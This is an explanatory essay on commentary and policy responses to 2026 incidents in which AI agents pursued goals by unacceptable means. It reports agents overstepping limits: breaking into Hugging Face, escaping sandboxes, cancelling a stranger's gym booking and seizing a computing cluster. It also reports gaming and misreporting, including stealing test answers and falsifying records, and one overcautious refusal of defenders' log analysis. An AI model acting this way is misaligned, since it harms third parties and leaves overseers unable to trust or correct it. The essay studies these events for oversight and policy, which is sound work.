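An Australian man asked his AI assistant to book him into a fitness class that was already full. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that the assistant found a flaw in the gym's software and booked him into classes months beyond the normal limit. When he asked it to move him up a waiting list, it discovered that one user could cancel another's reservation and removed a stranger.

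Commentators often discussed this case alongside the attack on Hugging Face because in both cases a person set an acceptable objective and agents found an unacceptable way to meet it. The commentators disagreed about who was at fault and whether tighter limits would prevent something worse.

### A wish granted as worded

In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called such agents genies, which do what people ask in ways they neither expect nor want. He wrote that OpenAI could tell its agents that stealing the answers doesn't count, but a clever agent can always find another unwanted route, because goals in human language are "always underspecified". In *AIs as Modern Genies*, Schneier and Raghavan proposed measuring a "genie coefficient", the distance between what an agent does and what the person meant. They observed that agents increasingly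 fail by carrying on, while ordinary software usually freezes or crashes.

Liming Zhu, a research director at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, wrote that theorists foresaw this problem as early as 1960, the year of Norbert Wiener's article. He thought that more rules would help, but that nobody can predict every route an agent might find, and that even a clear rule works only if the agent understands when it applies.

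Safeguards can also misjudge context. When Hugging Face's staff asked Claude to analyse the attack, it refused because the records were full of attack commands and it could not tell whether the staff were defenders or attackers. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the staff instead used GLM 5.2, an open Chinese model, to reconstruct a timeline of about 17,600 events.

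The genie comparison fits the gym case better than the Hugging Face attack. The man had said nothing about other people's reservations, whereas OpenAI had told its agents to use only one specified weakness. Schneier wrote that the model "didn't understand the difference" between solving the tasks and stealing the solutions. But METR's investigation, published several weeks later, found that many of the agents had recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Better wording helps much less with agents that understand their orders and carry on anyway than with agents that misunderstand them.

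Zhu argues that a bad plan is easier to recognise than to predict. Few people would think to forbid an assistant from cancelling a stranger's booking, but anyone who saw that step in a plan would object. He therefore wants a person or a separate AI system to inspect plans before an agent acts, and mentions Yoshua Bengio's proposed "Scientist AI" as a possible inspector. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their records, so an inspector could not rely on an agent's own description of its plan. Zhu recommends combining inspection with software rules, monitoring, reversible actions and human approval of critical steps.

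OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", but people who used the phrase disagreed about what it warned of. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) focuses on the hospitals, utilities and financial firms that would have to defend themselves as capable models spread. *'Warning shots' for AI*, a page from 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers in reducing AI risk, warns that companies are losing control of their own agents.

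A commentary in Lawfare noted that the phrase also serves OpenAI's interests, because describing a model as dangerous also advertises its power. The historian Lee Vinsel calls this "criti-hype". The commentary did not accuse the company of staging the attack, and Hugging Face had reported the intrusion before it knew whose models were responsible.

### Did anything go rogue?

Deven Desai, a professor of business law and ethics at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued in Mapping Ignorance's *The ‘WarGames’ problem* (2026) that only humans go rogue. Computer scientists have known for decades that software will pursue every option that serves its objective unless someone specifies what it may not do. Desai named this problem after the 1983 film *WarGames*. He objected to the word "rogue" mainly because it implies that the companies could have done little to control their agents. Techdirt's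 *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) also criticized the word, calling it an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures more important issues.

This explanation fits two of the cases well. Anthropic's prompt did not prohibit internet use, and the UK AI Security Institute had not told its agents to avoid deceiving people. It fits the OpenAI case less well, because OpenAI set limits and its agents broke through them. But OpenAI had switched off its filters, run the tests without its monitoring software and let a test continue after an alert. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* concludes that whoever removes known safety measures "owns what happens next". That applies whether or not the remaining limits were clear.

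Ken Archer, who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, and Nobel Suhendra, who studies computer science at Oxford, gave a philosophical version of the argument in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (2026). They argue that the usual fear of a machine that ruins the world by obeying a harmless order contains a contradiction. A machine that powerful would have to cope with situations nobody had prepared it for. People do this partly by noticing when a plan has become absurd and asking what it was for. Archer and Suhendra conclude that a machine would need the same ability to be generally intelligent, and so would not carry out the order literally.

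In their view, today's language models lack this ability. They call these models "plot extenders", which continue a story begun by the earlier text and cannot question whether it still makes sense. An agent stuck on an impossible test therefore keeps looking for a way to pass.

This account does not easily explain what some of the agents did. One of OpenAI's agents called the break-in "clearly unethical" and declined to join, and Google's Gemini stopped once it recognised that its targets were real companies. Archer and Suhendra could reply that these agents were continuing a different plot, about a conscientious employee. But if questioning a plan and carrying it out both count as extending the plot, no behaviour could show that they were wrong. Their argument also gives little reason to think the agents are safer, because an agent that can break into a company but cannot question its orders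 is close to what Wiener feared in 1960.

The choice of words also matters in court. Nate Soares, who runs a non-profit concerned with superintelligence, said in The Star's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) that the attack was "in a sense, GPT's first felony", because the models acted on their own initiative and committed crimes for which a person would be severely punished. American law does not treat a program as a criminal. Techdirt reports that in the summer of 2026 a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, ruled that a person, not an agent, is the one "accessing" a computer under the federal hacking law. The difficulty is in deciding which person that is.

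Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in, but apparently no one at OpenAI did. So even if Desai is morally right that the company is responsible for what its software does, a prosecutor may have nobody to charge. Sokhansanj therefore suggests that Congress may have to act.

### A cheap accident

The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes its title from Charles Perrow's theory that complex, tightly coupled systems will have serious accidents however well people manage them. The essay compares the attack to the Morris worm of November 1988. Robert Morris, a Cornell student, released a self-copying program meant only to measure the size of the early internet. A bug made it spread much faster than he intended, and within hours it had reached about 6,000 machines,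 roughly a tenth of the network.

Administrators who happened to know one another's phone numbers improvised a defence. The episode led to the first Computer Emergency Response Team, at Carnegie Mellon University, which began with four part-time workers. The essay argues that society should welcome minor accidents like this one and build the capacity to respond to the next, instead of prohibiting whole categories of experiment.

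Parts of the OpenAI incident do look like the accidents Perrow described. When staff rebuilt a failing service in early July, they erased the agents' message board without knowing it existed. Later, agents in a separate test, uninvolved in the attack on Hugging Face, found keys the attackers had left in a shared store. They used these keys to take control of one of OpenAI's computing clusters, which finally raised the alarm.

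But a theory about parts that fail in unexpected combinations explains little about parts that search for a way around each repair. Unlike the stuck valve at Three Mile Island, OpenAI's agents found a workaround, setting up a new message board within two days of losing the old one. Calling the accident "normal" also suggests that nobody could have prevented it. But Senator Josh Hawley, who opened an investigation of OpenAI in September, called it "reckless" to have continued testing after the company found that the test environment was compromised.

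Perrow thought some technologies were too dangerous to keep. The essay replies that society may decide that accepting an accident is better than redesigning the technology. That judgment depends on how bad the next accident will be, and a minor accident is poor evidence of that. The essay also admits that the network of response teams that grew out of the Morris worm took until about 2005 to build, and that nobody has that long to prepare for AI agents.

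### Was it a loss of control?

80,000 Hours calls the attack the first known case in which a company lost control of its AI systems so badly that the systems committed what would be a serious felony for a person. It thinks losing control of more powerful systems could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years. Hugging Face suffered little damage, but the agents might have attacked a hospital or a bank with weaker security, and companies have already trained much more capable systems.

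It also lists earlier cases that became public only in September. In May and June, OpenAI's agents had made about 17,000 edits to a German programming wiki, which they used to share answers and ways out of their sandboxes. OpenAI also confirmed that agents had attacked RubyGems, a software service, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, though it said they had carried out only "benign tasks".

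Much of the disagreement is about what "control" means. If control is lost when the people responsible cannot stop a system in time, OpenAI lost it, because the attack was over before the company knew about it. The International AI Safety Report sets a stricter standard, under which control is lost only when nobody has a clear way to regain it. The attack did not meet that standard because OpenAI could shut down the agents once it found them. For several days, though, the company's staff could not use their ability to shut down the agents because they did not know about the attack.

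AI companies moved quickly to lock down their test environments after the summer. The central problem, Ritika Verma argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (2026), is that the companies' ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what the models can do.

According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, AI safety experts thought the attack showed that OpenAI's models had reached the "critical" level of cybersecurity risk, at which OpenAI's policy calls for halting development until it has adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused some of its training, and by late August it had quarantined the research model.

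Others thought people were a greater danger than runaway agents. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, was more afraid of people using AI to oppress and kill others. Michael Dalton, an OpenAI researcher, told a security conference in August that attackers would soon deliberately deploy groups of agents like these. But attackers may be no better than OpenAI at keeping such agents on task.

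### The model, the limits or the company

Those who blame the model want to change how developers train it. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist quoted in NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong*, said that models will pursue an objective by any available means unless their training explicitly teaches them not to. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* that better infrastructure and safeguards "will not be enough" as models become more capable. He thinks developers have to fix the training itself, but says nobody knows how.

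The same persistence makes the agents valuable. Axios points out that in August, Claude made a major advance on a 167-year-old mathematical problem after 650 ideas had failed. The man overseeing it said he had mostly offered encouragement, such as "keep going". If developers trained a model to give up sooner, it might break out of fewer sandboxes but also prove fewer theorems. They need a model that keeps trying honest approaches but stops at a forbidden one. This is difficult because rewarding an agent for succeeding is much easier than rewarding it for stopping in the right place.

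Oren Etzioni wanted firm limits on what agents can touch and did not think training could ever be reliable enough. In GeekWire, he quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whose aim was a Claude that "almost never" goes against the spirit of its principles. Etzioni replied that "almost never" is not a safety property. Agents that carry out a million tasks a day and behave well in 99.9 per cent of them will misbehave a thousand times a day.

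Etzioni also answered two common objections to off switches. Some people fear that an AI will talk its owners out of using one. During the UK institute's tests, the maintainer who rejected an agent's malicious code had nearly accepted it, and Etzioni took this as a reason to build better barriers. Others say machines act too fast for anyone to stop. He replied that stock markets have the same problem and use circuit breakers that halt trading automatically.

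OpenAI's sandbox is the hardest case for Etzioni. Its only route to the internet was the package service, and the agents got through by finding a previously unknown flaw. A limit enforced by software is least reliable against a model that is very good at finding software flaws. OpenAI could have removed the route, but staff would then have had to supply every package the tests needed in advance.

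Schneier puts more weight on the harness. He argues that a smaller, cheaper model with a good harness can match a leading one, and that anyone can run an open model such as the Chinese Kimi K3 without safeguards. He therefore considers export controls, kill switches and pauses futile, and wants defenders to have the best models available. His argument is good when applied to criminals but weaker when applied to the attack on Hugging Face, because those agents were running on OpenAI's own computers, where a kill switch would have worked if someone had known to use it.

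Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, says in *the Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026) that AI developers had long expected such an incident and still do not know how to prevent one. American policy focuses on testing models before release, but most of the agents in the attack used a model that OpenAI never intended to release. The public learned of the attack only because the two companies chose to disclose it.

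Toner proposes regularly running the release tests on each company's best internal model, perhaps every three months. Later, governments might copy the "resident examiners" who work inside large banks. Companies might not do enough by themselves because, according to Cappos, competition leaves each of them little incentive to accept controls that its rivals do without.

### Kill switches and questions from Congress

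On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. It would also require them to report certain events, including ten or more deaths, $100 million in damage, or a model hiding its actions from monitoring.

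Lieu and Moran cited the attack on Hugging Face as an example, but their bill would probably not have required OpenAI to report it. The reporting duty covers only events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents were taking a test. The draft was dated 13 July, before anyone outside Hugging Face knew of the attack. A kill switch would not have helped much either, because OpenAI did not know the attack was happening.

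In August, 30 Democrats in the House of Representatives sent OpenAI 23 questions, and Representative Greg Casar later called its reply "insufficient". On 3 September, Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence and to pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. More than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had meanwhile called for collective defence against AI-driven cyberattacks but made no binding commitments.

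### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. 80,000 Hours counts 1,386 signers, including Amodei, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg.

Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* credits two groups, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, with organising the letter, and welcomes it for bringing AI companies and campaigners for a pause partly onto the same side. Part of the reason is that the letter called for the means to slow down, and people could support that without agreeing on when to use them.

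On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. This was a personal estimate, and nobody could calculate such a figure from the summer's incidents.

Days later, Amodei published an essay that called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly, with more outside observers and international cooperation. According to Franzen, the essay also claimed that AI could take over the entire internet in six to twelve months. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the call to slow down.

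In November, Amodei turned this into a plan for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their laboratories, much as Toner had suggested for regulators. The government could block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Amodei still opposed a general pause.

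David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in December in *AI leaders beg*. The term means that an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. Andrew Ng had made a similar accusation against large technology companies in 2023. Anthropic can afford assessments and resident evaluators more easily than a new competitor could. But the plan would also let the government block Anthropic's own training, which would be odd for the company to want if its only aim were to protect its lead. A fairer test of the charge would be whether the rules applied only to developers of the most powerful models or also to small companies.

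### The December bills and the European Commission

By 4 December, members of Congress had made three major proposals for regulating the most advanced AI, but none had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stricter state laws.

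- The *FRONTIER Act*, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The *MONITOR Act*, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The *SAFE AI Act*, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

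Requiring approval before release would not by itself have covered the research model that did most of the damage in July. The SAFE AI Act comes closer to addressing the problem Toner described. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, so a victim would not have to find a person who intended the break-in. But most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

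The European Union could use its AI Act, which since August 2026 has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In October The Next Web reported that the Commission was asking Anthropic and OpenAI how they contained and tested their models. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the act's research exemption covers such model tests.
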